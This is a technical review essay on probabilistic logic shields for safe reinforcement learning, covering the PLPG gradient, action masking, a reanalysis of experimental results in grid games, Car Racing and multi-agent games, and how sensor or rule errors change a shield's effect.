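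In their abstract, Yang and colleagues make a weaker claim that is easier to defend, that PLPG keeps the convergence guarantees of the policy gradient algorithm it is applied to. For the shielded policy gradient alone, this follows because π⁺ is itself a differentiable policy.

### Masking gives a valid gradient too

PLPG only needs gradients with respect to the policy's parameters. Once a rejection-based shield has fixed the set of permitted actions, dividing their probabilities by q is differentiable with respect to those parameters. Yang and colleagues write that rejection-based shields are not differentiable and so can't be used in the shielded policy gradient. Rounding a sensor reading isn't differentiable with respect to the reading, but PLPG doesn't need that gradient.

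Game-playing agents had used this technique for years under the name action masking. The software replaces the scores of invalid actions with a very large negative number, so the softmax gives them a probability of practically zero and renormalises the rest. Huang and Ontañón prove that the resulting gradient is a valid policy gradient for the masked policy, because in each state the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. In their example with four equally likely actions, if the third is invalid and the agent takes the first, the gradient becomes 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33.

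They also tested what happens if an agent samples from the masked policy but updates the unmasked one, which is exactly the mismatch in rejection-based training. In a simplified real-time strategy game, PPO agents had to harvest resources and bring them back to base. Choosing a unit meant choosing a cell on the map, and on the largest map only about two of the 576 cells usually contained a unit that the agent could command. This table shows how much of the training time the agents needed to reach a return of 40, averaged over four runs:

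| Map size | Masked policy updated | Unmasked policy updated |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 8.7% | 11.7% |
| 10 × 10 | 11.1% | 14.0% |
| 16 × 16 | 11.5% | 30.6% |
| 24 × 24 | 18.4% | 49.1% |

In this game, the mismatched agents learned more slowly, especially on large maps, and their policies changed much more sharply between updates. But their final returns were similar on the three larger maps, between 38.5 and 40, and better on the smallest map, at 59.6 against 40. The invalid actions were orders that the game would not carry out, so the experiment tested the training method but not safety.

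The agent learns nothing directly about an action the mask rules out, because the masked gradient for that action is zero. The same is true of PLPG when every action safety is 0 or 1, because the safety loss is zero and a rejected action's score does not affect π⁺. The agent may therefore keep proposing unsafe actions throughout training. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average return on the largest map fell from 40 to 17.4, and the agents tried to command a nonexistent unit about 150 times per episode, out of at most 200 steps. Even so, they did much better than agents trained with penalties for invalid actions instead of a mask, whose average return never exceeded 1 on the three larger maps.

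More recently, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) combine masking with learned sensors in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They train a network to recognise which facts hold in an image, find the most likely set of facts that fits the known constraints, and mask the actions those facts rule out. They train the renormalised policy with PPO. Choosing one set of facts prevents the policy's gradient from reaching the recognition network, so they train that network separately, using labels that record whether each transition broke a constraint.

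A graded shield could pass gradients back to its sensors, but Yang and colleagues don't do this in their experiments. It would also be risky, because a sensor network could reduce the safety loss by reporting fewer obstacles.

The mismatch can therefore be fixed without graded safety. Graded safety adds a penalty for the remaining risk and a way to learn about risky actions without executing them. Yang and colleagues' main comparison, with VSRL, can't separate these benefits from the effect of the corrected gradient, because their VSRL agents both round the sensor readings and train with the mismatched update. A masked agent that used the same rounded readings but updated π⁺ would isolate the contribution of graded safety, but their baselines don't include one.

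## What did the original experiments show?

Yang and colleagues compared PLPG with three other agents in three simulated games. PLPG usually had the fewest violations. But it still crashed thousands of times in the harder grid games, and most of its average advantage over VSRL comes from Car Racing.

### The games and the agents

In Stars, the agent moves around a 15 × 15 grid, collecting stars and avoiding stationary fires. It can stay where it is or move in one of four directions. It loses 0.1 points for each action, gains 1 for each star, and gains another 10 for collecting them all. The episode ends when the agent runs into a fire or reaches its 200th step. Pacman has the same grid and rewards, but moving ghosts replace the fires. In Car Racing, the agent has 1,000 frames to complete a lap without driving on the grass. Yang and colleagues replaced the original game's continuous steering,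 throttle and brake controls with five fixed actions. ProbLog's current limits would have made continuous controls difficult for the shield. In all three games, the policy network takes a small greyscale image as input.

Each game has two configurations. In Stars1 every move succeeds, while in Stars2 the agent slips sideways 10% of the time. Pacman1 has one ghost and Pacman2 has two. Car Racing2 has a track with more curves than Car Racing1.

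The first baseline is PPO with no shield and no safety sensors. The second is VSRL, the rejection-based shield that rounds its sensor readings. The third is ε-VSRL, Yang and colleagues' own variant, which has a small probability ε of accepting whatever action the agent proposes. They expected that relying less on the sensors would help VSRL cope with noise. All the shielded agents use the same sensors, which are either perfect or noisy. Yang and colleagues trained each agent for 600,000 steps with each of five random seeds and averaged the results.

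Yang and colleagues report two scores. The normalised return is the average return over the last 100 episodes, rescaled so that 1 stands for 45 points in Stars, 40 in Pacman and 900 in Car Racing. The cumulative violation is the number of violations since the start of training, rescaled so that 1 stands for 15,000 violations in Stars and Pacman2, and 7,000 in Pacman1. For Car Racing, the stated range is 0 to 1, which can't be a range of counts. The score there may be a share of episodes or of steps, but they don't define it.

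The return measures the agent's performance at the end of training, while the violation score includes every crash during training. A low violation score therefore means that the agent learned safely, but it doesn't give the crash rate of the finished policy.

### Results by game

This table shows the violation score of each agent with noisy sensors, followed by its return in brackets. PPO has no safety sensors, so its scores are the same in both settings.

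| Configuration | PPO | VSRL | ε-VSRL | PLPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars1 | 0.90 (0.68) | 0.00 (0.61) | 0.03 (0.64) | 0.01 (0.74) |
| Stars2 | 0.89 (0.50) | 0.59 (0.43) | 0.52 (0.46) | 0.35 (0.46) |
| Pacman1 | 0.92 (0.74) | 0.72 (0.71) | 0.65 (0.75) | 0.65 (0.71) |
| Pacman2 | 0.82 (0.56) | 0.67 (0.46) | 0.62 (0.51) | 0.59 (0.62) |
| Car Racing1 | 0.60 (0.77) | 0.82 (0.83) | 0.47 (0.88) | 0.18 (0.83) |
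| Car Racing2 | 0.55 (0.58) | 0.51 (0.67) | 0.45 (0.70) | 0.17 (0.74) |

PLPG had the fewest violations in four of the six configurations and tied with ε-VSRL in Pacman1. In Stars1, VSRL had very slightly fewer violations. PLPG also had the highest return in three configurations, so its lower violation scores did not generally come from avoiding the task.

These agents were still far from safe. In Pacman2, PLPG's score of 0.59 converts to about 8,850 crashes, compared with 10,050 for VSRL and 12,300 for PPO. Averaged over the whole of training, the PLPG agent ran into a ghost about once every 68 steps. In Pacman1 it crashed about 4,550 times, or once every 132 steps. It crashed this often even though its shield looked two steps ahead in Pacman.

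Stars1 is the only configuration where a shield nearly eliminated violations. PLPG crashed about 150 times there, while PPO crashed 13,500 times. In Stars2, PLPG crashed about 5,250 times, VSRL 8,850 times and PPO 13,350 times. Both configurations have the same kind of fire hazard, but the agent in Stars2 can slip into a fire, and the preprint's Stars shield program has no rule for slipping.

PLPG's largest advantage over the other agents is in Car Racing, which accounts for 72% of its average advantage over VSRL. VSRL did worse than unshielded PPO in Car Racing1, and Yang and colleagues attribute its difficulties in this game to the car's inertia, which the safety sensors don't capture. In the four grid configurations, the average violation score is 0.40 for PLPG and 0.50 for VSRL.

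With perfect sensors, PLPG had the fewest violations in five configurations, and neither shielded agent had a measurable number in Stars1.

### Recomputing the headline figures

Yang and colleagues summarise the results as percentages, averaged over the six configurations. The published version repeats the preprint's percentages but omits its detailed result tables, so the recalculated figures here use the tables in the preprint. They don't match the percentages if "lower" has its usual meaning of a relative reduction:

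| PLPG's violations compared with | Stated reduction | Difference in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, perfect sensors | 50.2% | 44.2 | 57% |
| VSRL, perfect sensors | 25.7% | 23.7 | 41% |
| PPO, noisy sensors | 51.3% | 45.5 | 58% |
| VSRL, noisy sensors | 24.5% | 22.7 | 41% |
| ε-VSRL, noisy sensors | 13.5% | 13.2 | 29% |

A point here is one hundredth of the normalised scale. For example, the average violation score with noisy sensors is 0.325 for PLPG and 0.552 for VSRL, so PLPG's score is 22.7 points lower, or 41% lower in relative terms.

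The stated figures are almost certainly differences in points, since they are closer to those differences overall and nearly all the returns match them exactly. Yang and colleagues say that PLPG's return is 0.5% higher than PPO's and 4.8% higher than VSRL's with perfect sensors, and 4.5% and 6.5% higher with noisy ones, and all four numbers equal the differences in points. The only return comparison that doesn't match is the one with ε-VSRL, where they state 6.7% and the table gives 2.7 points, which may be a misprint. The remaining mismatches, of up to six points in the violation figures, have no obvious explanation.

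The mistake understates PLPG's effectiveness, because the relative reductions are larger than the stated ones. But the averages are a poor summary in either form, because they combine crash counts on two different scales with an undefined score for Car Racing. Choosing different ranges would therefore change the averages.

Yang and colleagues also mix up figures in their discussion of Car Racing. They write that, compared with PPO, ε-VSRL reduced violations by 37.8% and PLPG by 50.2%, while VSRL increased them by 18%. Only the 18% is for Car Racing alone. The 50.2% is the average for all games with perfect sensors, and 37.8 is the difference between the noisy-sensor averages of 51.3 and 13.5. For Car Racing, the table gives a reduction of 38.5 points for PLPG with perfect sensors and 11.5 for ε-VSRL.

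### What each gradient contributes

Yang and colleagues also trained agents with only one of PLPG's two parts, the shielded policy gradient or the gradient of the safety loss. These are the average scores over the six configurations, with VSRL included for comparison:

| Agent | Violations, perfect sensors | Return, perfect sensors | Violations, noisy sensors | Return, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
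| VSRL | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Safety gradient only | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Shielded policy gradient only | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Both (PLPG) | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.68 |

The results with perfect sensors help separate the effect of the corrected gradient from that of graded safety. The rules in these games contain no probabilities, so with perfect sensors every action has a safety of 0 or 1. VSRL and the agent trained with only the shielded policy gradient then filter out the same actions, and differ mainly in which policy they update. The shielded-gradient agent had a higher return in all six configurations. It also had fewer violations in five, and both agents had 0.00 violations in Stars1. Updating the policy that acts therefore improved results substantially by itself, and an ordinary action mask would have allowed the same improvement.

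With noisy sensors, most of the improvement in safety came from the safety loss. The shielded policy gradient alone lowered the average violation score from VSRL's 0.55 to 0.49, and adding the safety loss lowered it to 0.33. The effect was clearest in Stars1, where the agent trained without the safety loss had the highest return of any agent, 0.95, but ran into fires about 4,350 times. Adding the safety loss reduced the return to 0.74 and the number of crashes to about 150. This fits the earlier argument that an agent trained through a graded shield can learn to cancel out the shield when risky actions are rewarding.

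The safety loss didn't help in every configuration. Without it, the agent's violation score was 0.01 lower in both Pacman configurations with noisy sensors, and its return in Pacman1 was higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.71. In Car Racing1 with perfect sensors, the agent with only the safety gradient had a violation score of 0.14 and a return of 1.00, both better than full PLPG's 0.21 and 0.62.

It isn't clear exactly how Yang and colleagues trained that agent. The safety loss contains no information about reward, so it alone would not train an agent to finish a lap or collect stars. The agent probably also learned from reward through the ordinary, unshielded policy gradient. If so, its results show the effect of adding a safety loss to PPO without reweighting. Its average violation score with noisy sensors was 0.55, compared with 0.78 for plain PPO.

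Some of the results with perfect sensors are also puzzling. When every action safety is 0 or 1, the safety loss is zero, so PLPG should train identically with or without it. The violation scores do match in Stars1 and both Pacman configurations, but they differ in Stars2 (0.53 without the safety loss, 0.42 with it) and Car Racing1 (0.58 without, 0.21 with).

The results may vary this much from one set of five seeds to another, or the software may have computed the loss differently from the paper's formula. For example, it might have used the safety of the base policy, which falls below 1 whenever that policy proposes a rejected action. Yang and colleagues count the average difference as evidence for combining the gradients, but their formula can't explain it.

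### Varying α and ε

Yang and colleagues tried five values of the safety coefficient α with noisy sensors. Averaged over the six configurations, the scores are:

| α | Violations | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Raising the penalty weight α from 0 to 0.1 reduced violations by more than a quarter and hardly changed the average return. Raising it to 1 reduced the return without making the agents safer on average, although the violation score in Stars2 fell from 0.44 to 0.35.

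Raising α from 1 to 5 cut the return from 0.74 to 0.17 in Stars1 and from 0.60 to 0.21 in Car Racing2. Violations also rose, and the average score of 0.60 was worse than with no penalty at all. An agent that had only become too cautious would have a low return but few violations. In Stars1, it could stay still and never touch a fire, yet the agent with α = 5 crashed about 7,500 times. The large penalty therefore seems to have disrupted training. Yang and colleagues say that the best values are generally between 0.1 and 1, but they don't explain the failure at 5.

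α matters less in some tasks. Chatterji and Acar later trained PLPG to balance a pole with α set to 0.5, 1 and 2, and found no significant difference. All three versions learned a nearly perfectly safe policy within ten training episodes, while unshielded PPO ended with an average safety of about 0.88. PPO earned more reward, though with more variation, and none of the agents seemed to have finished learning after 500 episodes.

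For ε-VSRL, Yang and colleagues tried eight values of ε, from 0, which is plain VSRL, to 1, which is plain PPO. They describe the effect as insignificant, but it was very large in Stars1, where the violation score rose steadily from 0.00 at ε = 0 to 0.07 at 0.01, 0.54 at 0.1 and 0.90 at 1. In Car Racing, where PLPG beats ε-VSRL most clearly, the lowest scores came at ε = 0.5. At that setting the shield accepts any proposal half the time, although the baseline is described as doing so with a "small probability".

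The averages can also be noisy. In Car Racing2, the violation score goes from 0.51 to 0.62, 0.75, 0.86, 0.57, 0.95, 0.45 and 0.55 as ε increases. There is no obvious reason for the true effect to rise and fall like this, so much of the variation is probably chance.

### Limits of the comparison

Yang and colleagues chose the values of α and ε that gave the fewest violations in each configuration. The scores in the main table are identical to those in the sweeps, which suggests they reported the same runs they used to choose the values. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to make a method look better than it is. This favours PLPG over VSRL and PPO, which had no corresponding setting to tune, but it also favours ε-VSRL, which had eight candidate values compared with five for PLPG.

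The sweep suggests that the choice of α had little effect on the overall result. With α = 0.1 everywhere, PLPG's average violation score would have been 0.35 instead of 0.33, still well below ε-VSRL's 0.46, and its average return would have been 0.74 instead of 0.68.

Five seeds are few for deep reinforcement learning, and the tables contain averages without standard deviations or confidence intervals. The differences in Car Racing are large, as are those between the shielded agents and PPO in the grid games. But PLPG's lead of 0.03 over ε-VSRL in Pacman2 could easily be due to chance.

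Yang and colleagues also trained each agent on one fixed map, with the same starting position in every episode, and measured its performance on that map. The experiments therefore don't test whether a policy learned through the shield remains safe on a new track or a grid with fires in different places.

PPO had less information than the other agents. The shielded agents' noisy sensors were neural networks trained beforehand on 3,000 images for the grid games and 2,000 for Car Racing, while PPO had to learn to recognise danger from the rewards, which gave it little help. When it crashed in Stars or Pacman, it lost only the points it could still have earned, and driving on the grass carried no direct penalty. The comparison with PPO therefore measures the combined value of the sensors, the rules and the shield. Yang and colleagues could have separated their effects by giving PPO the sensor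 readings as extra inputs, or by subtracting reward for each violation.

The experiments also left out shields that need a model of the environment, because the agents don't have one. But Jansen and colleagues' shield needs only a model of the ghosts' movements, so it would have been a natural comparison in Pacman with perfect sensors.

Yang and colleagues also don't test constrained optimisation, a family of methods that maximise the return while trying to keep the expected number of violations below a chosen limit, though they cite it as related work. Two of its standard algorithms are constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each update to respect the limit, and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for violations and adjusts the penalty's weight during training.

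These algorithms might not have done well. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with PPO trained under a different shield. It used a fairly loose violation limit of 0.5, because the two algorithms seemed to perform poorly with smaller ones, and averaged only three runs. Neither converged within a million steps in four of the test environments. In the other two, which were quite simple, CPO found the best policy while staying roughly within the limit, but took much longer than the shielded agent, and PPO-Lagrangian again failed to converge. The tasks and the shield differed from Yang and colleagues', so this doesn't show how PLPG would have compared.

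## Has it worked beyond small single-agent games?

Researchers have since tried probabilistic logic shields on groups of agents, in a dungeon game and in a simulated city. Shielded groups earned far more reward than unshielded ones, but mostly because the shields contained instructions for cooperating. The dungeon-game demonstration did not include measurements, and there appears to be no published test on a robot or a vehicle.

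### One shield per agent

The multi-agent work comes from the University of Amsterdam. Its first version, Chatterji and Acar's *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024), covered only two-player games. The revised version, published at ECAI 2025, a European AI conference, added groups of up to five agents.

At every step, each agent draws an action from its own shielded policy, which it computes with its own ProbLog program and sensor readings. The environment then applies all the actions at once. The agents don't coordinate their shields, so the computation needed for shielding grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

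Chatterji and Acar also use "safe" in a broader sense than Yang and colleagues do. For them, an agent is safe if it follows the rules in its shield, and the rules can describe any behaviour the designer wants, such as a social norm. In most of their games, the safe behaviour is to cooperate.

Chatterji and Acar prove that the joint policy of shielded agents is at least as safe as that of the same agents without shields. This means that each agent's policy safety, as computed by its own program, is no lower in any state the agents can reach. The proof applies Yang and colleagues' single-agent result to each agent in turn. They point out that the guarantee holds in expectation and not at every step, so a shielded agent can still break its rules.

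The guarantee also doesn't cover dangers from the agents' combined actions unless the rules account for them. If two robots approach the same empty cell from opposite sides, and each shield treats a move into an empty cell as safe, both robots may enter the cell and collide, even though each policy was perfectly safe according to its own program.

Chatterji and Acar add that the joint policy is strictly safer whenever any agent's base policy breaks its rules. This is too strong because, as in the single-agent case, a shield does not make the agent safer when every action it might take is equally unsafe.

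### A safety term for Q-learning

A Q-learning agent derives its policy from its values Q(s,a), which estimate the return after taking action a in state s. Training reduces the squared difference between each value and a target, which is the reward r plus the discounted value of what comes next. Chatterji and Acar add the safety loss to this and call the method probabilistic logic temporal-difference learning (PLTD):

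L = E [ (r + γX − Q(s,a))² − α log P_π⁺(safe|s) ]

In ordinary Q-learning, X is the highest value of any action in the next state. In an on-policy variant, X is the value of the action the agent takes next.

The safety term pushes the values of risky actions below their targets and those of safe actions above them. A short calculation gives the size of the push. Suppose the agent keeps its values in a table, turns them into a policy with the softmax function and learns from actions drawn from the shielded policy. For a fixed target y, the loss is then lowest when

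Q(s,a) = y + (α/2) · (P(safe|s,a) − P_π⁺(safe|s)) / P_π⁺(safe|s)

With the shielded policy from the driving example and α = 1, the value of accelerating would settle 0.32 below its target. Action safety is never negative, so the term can lower a value by at most α/2, which is very little in a game where returns reach the hundreds.

The safety term may have no effect on an ε-greedy agent, which takes the action with the highest value but picks at random with a small probability ε. A slight change in the values usually leaves this policy unchanged, so the term has no gradient. Chatterji and Acar tested both kinds of policy.

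Chatterji and Acar first tried PLTD on the pole-balancing task in which PLPG quickly became almost perfectly safe. The shield made no significant difference to the safety of the Q-learning agents, which generally scored above 0.9 with or without it. They suggest that the constraint may have been easy to satisfy. Another likely reason, for the ε-greedy agents, is that the policy becomes nearly deterministic, which leaves the shield little to reweight. Once ε has fallen to 0.02, the agent takes the action it prefers, out of two, with probability 0.99.

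### Games with the answer in the shield

In Stag-Hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. They earn 5 points each if both choose the stag and 2 each if both choose the hare, but a player who hunts the stag alone is penalized. Both matching choices are Nash equilibria, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Unshielded agents settle on the hare because it is less risky.

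In Centipede, two players share a pot that grows as long as both continue. A player who stops takes slightly more than half, so each has a reason to stop just before the other. A first player who reasons backwards from the last round should stop immediately.

Markov Stag-Hunt is a version of the stag hunt played on a 5 × 5 grid with one stag and two plants. Two agents who reach the stag at the same time earn 10 points each, while an agent who reaches it alone loses 2. A plant is worth 2 points. Each episode lasts 200 steps.

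These are the average training returns of the PPO agents. The figures for Stag-Hunt are per round, and the others are per episode:

| Game | Shield | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stag-Hunt | None | 1.99 |
| Stag-Hunt | Forbids hunting hare | 5.00 |
| Centipede | None | 42.35 |
| Centipede | Forbids stopping | 100.50 |
| Markov Stag-Hunt | None | 13.71 |
| Markov Stag-Hunt | Weak | 68.48 |
| Markov Stag-Hunt | Strong | 386.86 |

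The shields in the first two games leave each agent only one action, so a program with no learning would have done equally well. Two agents that can't hunt hare always hunt the stag and earn 5 points each, and two agents that can't stop in Centipede always play to the end. The shielded returns in these games didn't vary between runs, and Q-learning agents behind the same Centipede shield also earned exactly 100.50.

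Chatterji and Acar prove that a designer can force an agent to take any given action by declaring all the others unsafe. These two experiments therefore confirm that players get higher rewards when both are made to cooperate, but they don't test whether a shield helps agents learn.

A subtler Stag-Hunt shield steers the agents towards the game's third equilibrium, in which each hunts the stag 60% of the time. It uses the agent's last 50 actions to set the danger of each choice. The danger of hunting the stag is the gap between 0.6 and the share of stag hunts, and the danger of hunting hare is the gap between 0.4 and the share of hare hunts. Agents with this shield hunted the stag about 58% of the time and earned 2.57 points per round.

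The printed program can't explain that result, because the two shares add up to one and the two gaps are therefore always equal. For example, if an agent has hunted the stag in 80% of its last 50 rounds, both gaps are 0.2 and both actions have a safety of 0.8. The shield then leaves the policy unchanged, and the safety loss has no gradient. The software may have differed from the printed program, or the record of past actions may not have been full.

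This shield also uses ProbLog's probabilities differently. The 0.2 is a distance from a target, not the chance of an event, so the "probability of being safe" is a score for how closely the agent follows the designer's plan.

In the fourth game, a public goods game, the shield encodes a moral choice. Each of two players has two coins and either keeps them or puts them in a pot. The game multiplies the pot by a number f, which changes every round, and splits it evenly. A contributed coin returns f/2 to its owner, so a player profits from contributing only if f is above 2. Chatterji and Acar present their shield as a guide to the equilibrium for the average f, but it favours contributing once the estimated average reaches 1. Between 1 and 2, the pair gains if both contribute, although each player would earn more by keeping the coins. Many designers would want that rule, but the agents don't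 learn it themselves because the designer builds it into the shield.

### Weak and strong rules

The Markov Stag-Hunt experiments are more informative, because they compare two sets of rules in the same game. The weak shield intervenes only when both agents are next to the stag, and then requires them to move towards it. The strong shield also makes a distant agent approach the stag and makes an agent that arrives first wait for the other. These are the results per episode:

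| | No shield | Weak shield | Strong shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants harvested | 18.74 | 18.73 | 11.33 |
| Stags hunted | 0.09 | 12.80 | 77.32 |
| Penalties for hunting alone | 5.50 | 14.25 | 11.07 |
| Return | 13.71 | 68.48 | 386.86 |
| Safety score | – | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The returns match the other rows only if the stag row counts each hunter's reward separately and the return is averaged over the two agents. The strong shield therefore led to about 39 joint hunts per episode, or one every five steps.

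Most of this probably comes from the rules. With the strong shield, an agent that isn't yet next to the stag can choose between at most two directions, such as left and up. Once it is next to the stag, the rules usually determine its action. Testing an untrained network with the same shield would show how much learning adds to the return.

The safety scores are almost identical, although the return is more than five times higher with the strong shield. Each score measures how well the agents follow their own shield's rules, and the weak rules are easy to follow. They allow any action by an agent far from the stag, and even count hunting alone as perfectly safe. A program that labeled every action safe would give every agent a score of 1. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that the rules are good, and a fair comparison needs a measure that doesn't depend on the shields' own rules.

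The nearest thing to harm in this game is the penalty for hunting alone. Both shields increased it, so the unshielded agents would count as safest if safety meant avoiding penalties. Chatterji and Acar explain that agents who try to cooperate take more risks. However, the share of failed attempts fell from nearly all without a shield to 53% with the weak shield and 13% with the strong one.

The scores are also lower than they should be. The sensors in both programs give only yes-or-no readings, so every action has a safety of 0 or 1, and in almost every position at least one action is safe. The shielded policies should therefore score almost 1.00. The reported scores are probably for the base policies, before the shield removes the forbidden actions.

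### Shielding only some of the agents

In a real system, some agents may have no shield. Chatterji and Acar tested this with five agents, giving shields to between zero and five of them. They also compared agents that shared no networks, agents that shared only the critic (the network that estimates returns), and agents that shared both the critic and the policy network.

In the five-player public goods game, the shielded agents always contributed. Cooperation rose with the number of shields, but part of that increase is automatic, because if three of five agents have to contribute, the cooperation rate is at least 60%. Comparing set-ups with the same number of shields controls for this, and agents that shared both networks cooperated at least as much as agents in the other set-ups.

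Sharing can also spread a harmful rule. When contributed coins lost half their value on average (a mean multiplier of 0.5), the agents that shared both networks still cooperated the most, and their rewards fell as more of them had shields.

The results in the five-agent Markov Stag-Hunt were similar. When two of the five agents had strong shields, fully sharing networks already produced clearly more cooperation than the other set-ups. With more shields, full sharing also gave the highest returns and the most penalties for hunting alone. Agents with fully shared networks and no shields did worst of all, so sharing alone didn't produce cooperation.

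Chatterji and Acar say that the shielded agents pass on their behaviour through the gradients they send to the shared network. In the public goods game, PLPG's formula gives no such gradients. An agent whose shield permits only one action takes it with probability 1, so changing the network affects neither the shielded policy nor the safety loss. The software may have computed the safety loss from the base policy instead, as it may have in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

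Chatterji and Acar list several limits of their method. Solving the logic programs takes much more computation as the numbers of states and actions grow. Experts have to write the rules in advance, which is straightforward in simple games but hard in changing real-world systems. The strong shield worked better than the weak one but needed more hand-designed rules. They also warn that such rules can introduce biases, leave definitions incomplete or create vulnerabilities.

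### A dungeon game and a toolkit

The KU Leuven group has made the method easier to try. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Debot, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) presents software for using the shields in MiniHack, a toolkit for building small levels in the style of the dungeon game NetHack. The software connects ProbLog to Stable Baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement learning algorithms.

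A user defines the level in MiniHack, then supplies the shield with a ProbLog file of safety rules and a function that turns the agent's observation into sensor values. Creating the shield and training a PPO agent with it then takes three lines of code. For a level with a lava cliff, the essential rule is that moving in a direction is unsafe if there is lava there.

Debot and colleagues built four levels: the cliff, a room where monsters chase the agent, a slippery floor with randomly placed lava, and a room where the agent needs a key to open a door. The shield in the key room recommends fetching the key before going to the door, so it again contains advice about the task as well as danger. On the project's website, visitors can compare shielded and unshielded agents at different stages of training, add lava or monsters, and swap one shield for another.

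The demonstration paper states that shielded agents train more safely, learn faster and generalise better than agents that only receive penalties for danger. The project page, *NeSy MiniHack*, reports that agents die significantly less during training. Neither source gives figures. The page also says the project won the award for best technical demonstration at AAAI 2025, a major conference on artificial intelligence.

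Debot and colleagues also claim that a user can add lava or monsters, or change the shield, and still guarantee the agent's safety without retraining it. This is plausible for the cliff, where the game gives the shield the exact position of the lava, but doubtful on the slippery floor, where an agent can choose a safe direction and still slide into lava.

Their own illustration shows that a graded shield can fall well short of guaranteeing safety. Before shielding, the agent has a 70% chance of moving right, where the probability of lava is 0.9. Shielding lowers that chance to 19%. Across all possible moves, the shield reduces the chance of stepping into lava from 64% to 20%.

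### Robots and vehicles

No published study appears to have put a probabilistic logic shield on a physical robot, drone or vehicle, though a company could be using one without saying so. The closest the shields have come to driving is the Car Racing game and the simulated city in which Ascari and colleagues tested navigation, although AIhub's article introduced the method by asking whether readers would trust a self-driving car. Ascari and colleagues name CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, as a natural next step.

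Other kinds of probabilistic shield have come closer to practical use. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes one for automated valet parking, tested in a driving simulator. Like Jansen and colleagues' shield, this shield uses a model checker to calculate probabilities, in this case the probability of hitting a pedestrian. It overrides the car's controls when that probability exceeds a threshold. Very unlikely dangers fall below the threshold, so the shield interrupts the car less often with measures such as emergency braking.

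A real vehicle's sensors would also make mistakes. The later studies did not follow up on Yang et al.'s tests with noisy sensors. Debot et al. and Ascari et al. assume perfect sensors, and Chatterji and Acar's shields receive their inputs directly from the game or from the agents' own records.

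## What happens when the safety model is wrong?

Yang and colleagues prove that shielding never makes a policy less safe in any state, as measured by the shield program's own estimate of safety. AIhub's article describes the shielded policy as "guaranteed to be safer" than the original, but whether the car actually crashes less often depends on how accurate the estimate is. If the estimate is wrong enough, the shield makes crashes more likely, even though estimated safety still improves.

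### Where the errors come from

A sensor can misread the scene. Suppose a neural network processing camera images mistakes the side of a white lorry for open sky and assigns a probability of 0 to an obstacle ahead. The crash rule for accelerating then has no effect, so the program rates accelerating as perfectly safe.

A sensor can also be accurate overall but overconfident. Suppose a network gives a 0.01 probability of an obstacle for every foggy image, although one foggy road in five is blocked. If only 5% of the images are foggy and the network gets all the others right, it is 99% accurate. In fog, however, the program uses a 1% chance of an obstacle when the true chance is 20%. A sensor is well calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that a reading of 0.2 means there is an obstacle in 20% of such cases.

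The rules can be incomplete or mistaken even if the sensors are perfect. The driving program, for example, lacks a rule for rolling towards a red light. The Car Racing program in Yang and colleagues' preprint has a sensor for grass in front of the car, but no rule uses it. If the car has spun to face straight at the grass, with track on both sides, the program rates all five actions as safe.

A rule can also have the wrong probability. If the designer puts the chance of a crash when accelerating towards an obstacle at 0.3, and the correct figure is 0.9, the program overestimates the probability that accelerating is safe. With a sensor reading of 0.8 for the obstacle, it computes that probability as 0.76 instead of 0.28.

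The safety model can also leave out a variable that matters. The driving program contains no fact for speed, so it gives the same crash probabilities at walking pace and on a motorway, and rates braking as perfectly safe even if the car is going too fast to stop.

Finally, the program may treat facts as independent when they are not. Suppose a lorry is either straight ahead or in the lane to the right, with equal probability, so both sensors read 0.5. To change lanes, the car has to pass through both places. The program computes a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance that both are clear, but the lorry always occupies one of them, so the correct chance is zero.

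### When a faulty shield still helps

A short calculation from Yang and colleagues' reweighting formula shows when the shield helps despite such errors. They don't make this calculation themselves.

Let q(a) be the program's estimate of the safety of action a in the current state, and let p(a) be its true safety. Write q̄ and p̄ for the averages of the two under the base policy π. The shield multiplies each action's probability by q(a)/q̄, so the true safety of the shielded policy is

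Σₐ π⁺(a) · p(a) = Σₐ π(a) · q(a) · p(a) / q̄

Subtracting the true safety of the base policy, p̄, gives the change that the shield causes:

(Σₐ π(a) · q(a) · p(a) − q̄ · p̄) / q̄ = Cov_π(q, p) / q̄

The numerator is the covariance of estimated and true safety under the base policy. The shield helps if this covariance is positive, which means that the actions the program rates above average tend to be safer than average. The shield does harm if the covariance is negative and makes no difference if it is zero. When the estimates are exactly right, q equals p and the covariance becomes the variance of action safety, which gives the same gain as before.

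For the driving example, assume that the original program is exactly right. Accelerating then has a true safety of 0.28, and the base policy has a true safety of 0.592. Now change only the reading of the front sensor, which should be 0.8:

| Front sensor reading | Estimated safety of accelerating | Shielded probability of accelerating | Estimated safety of shielded policy | True safety of shielded policy |
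|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.525 | 0.959 | 0.580 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.502 | 0.911 | 0.595 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.415 | 0.800 | 0.651 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.28 | 0.236 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.832 | 0.850 |

With a reading of 0, the shield lowers true safety from 0.592 to 0.580. The program assigns no risk to accelerating but some risk to the two turns, so the shield shifts probability away from the turns, mostly to accelerating. The safety computed by the program still rises from 0.952 to 0.959, as the proof guarantees.

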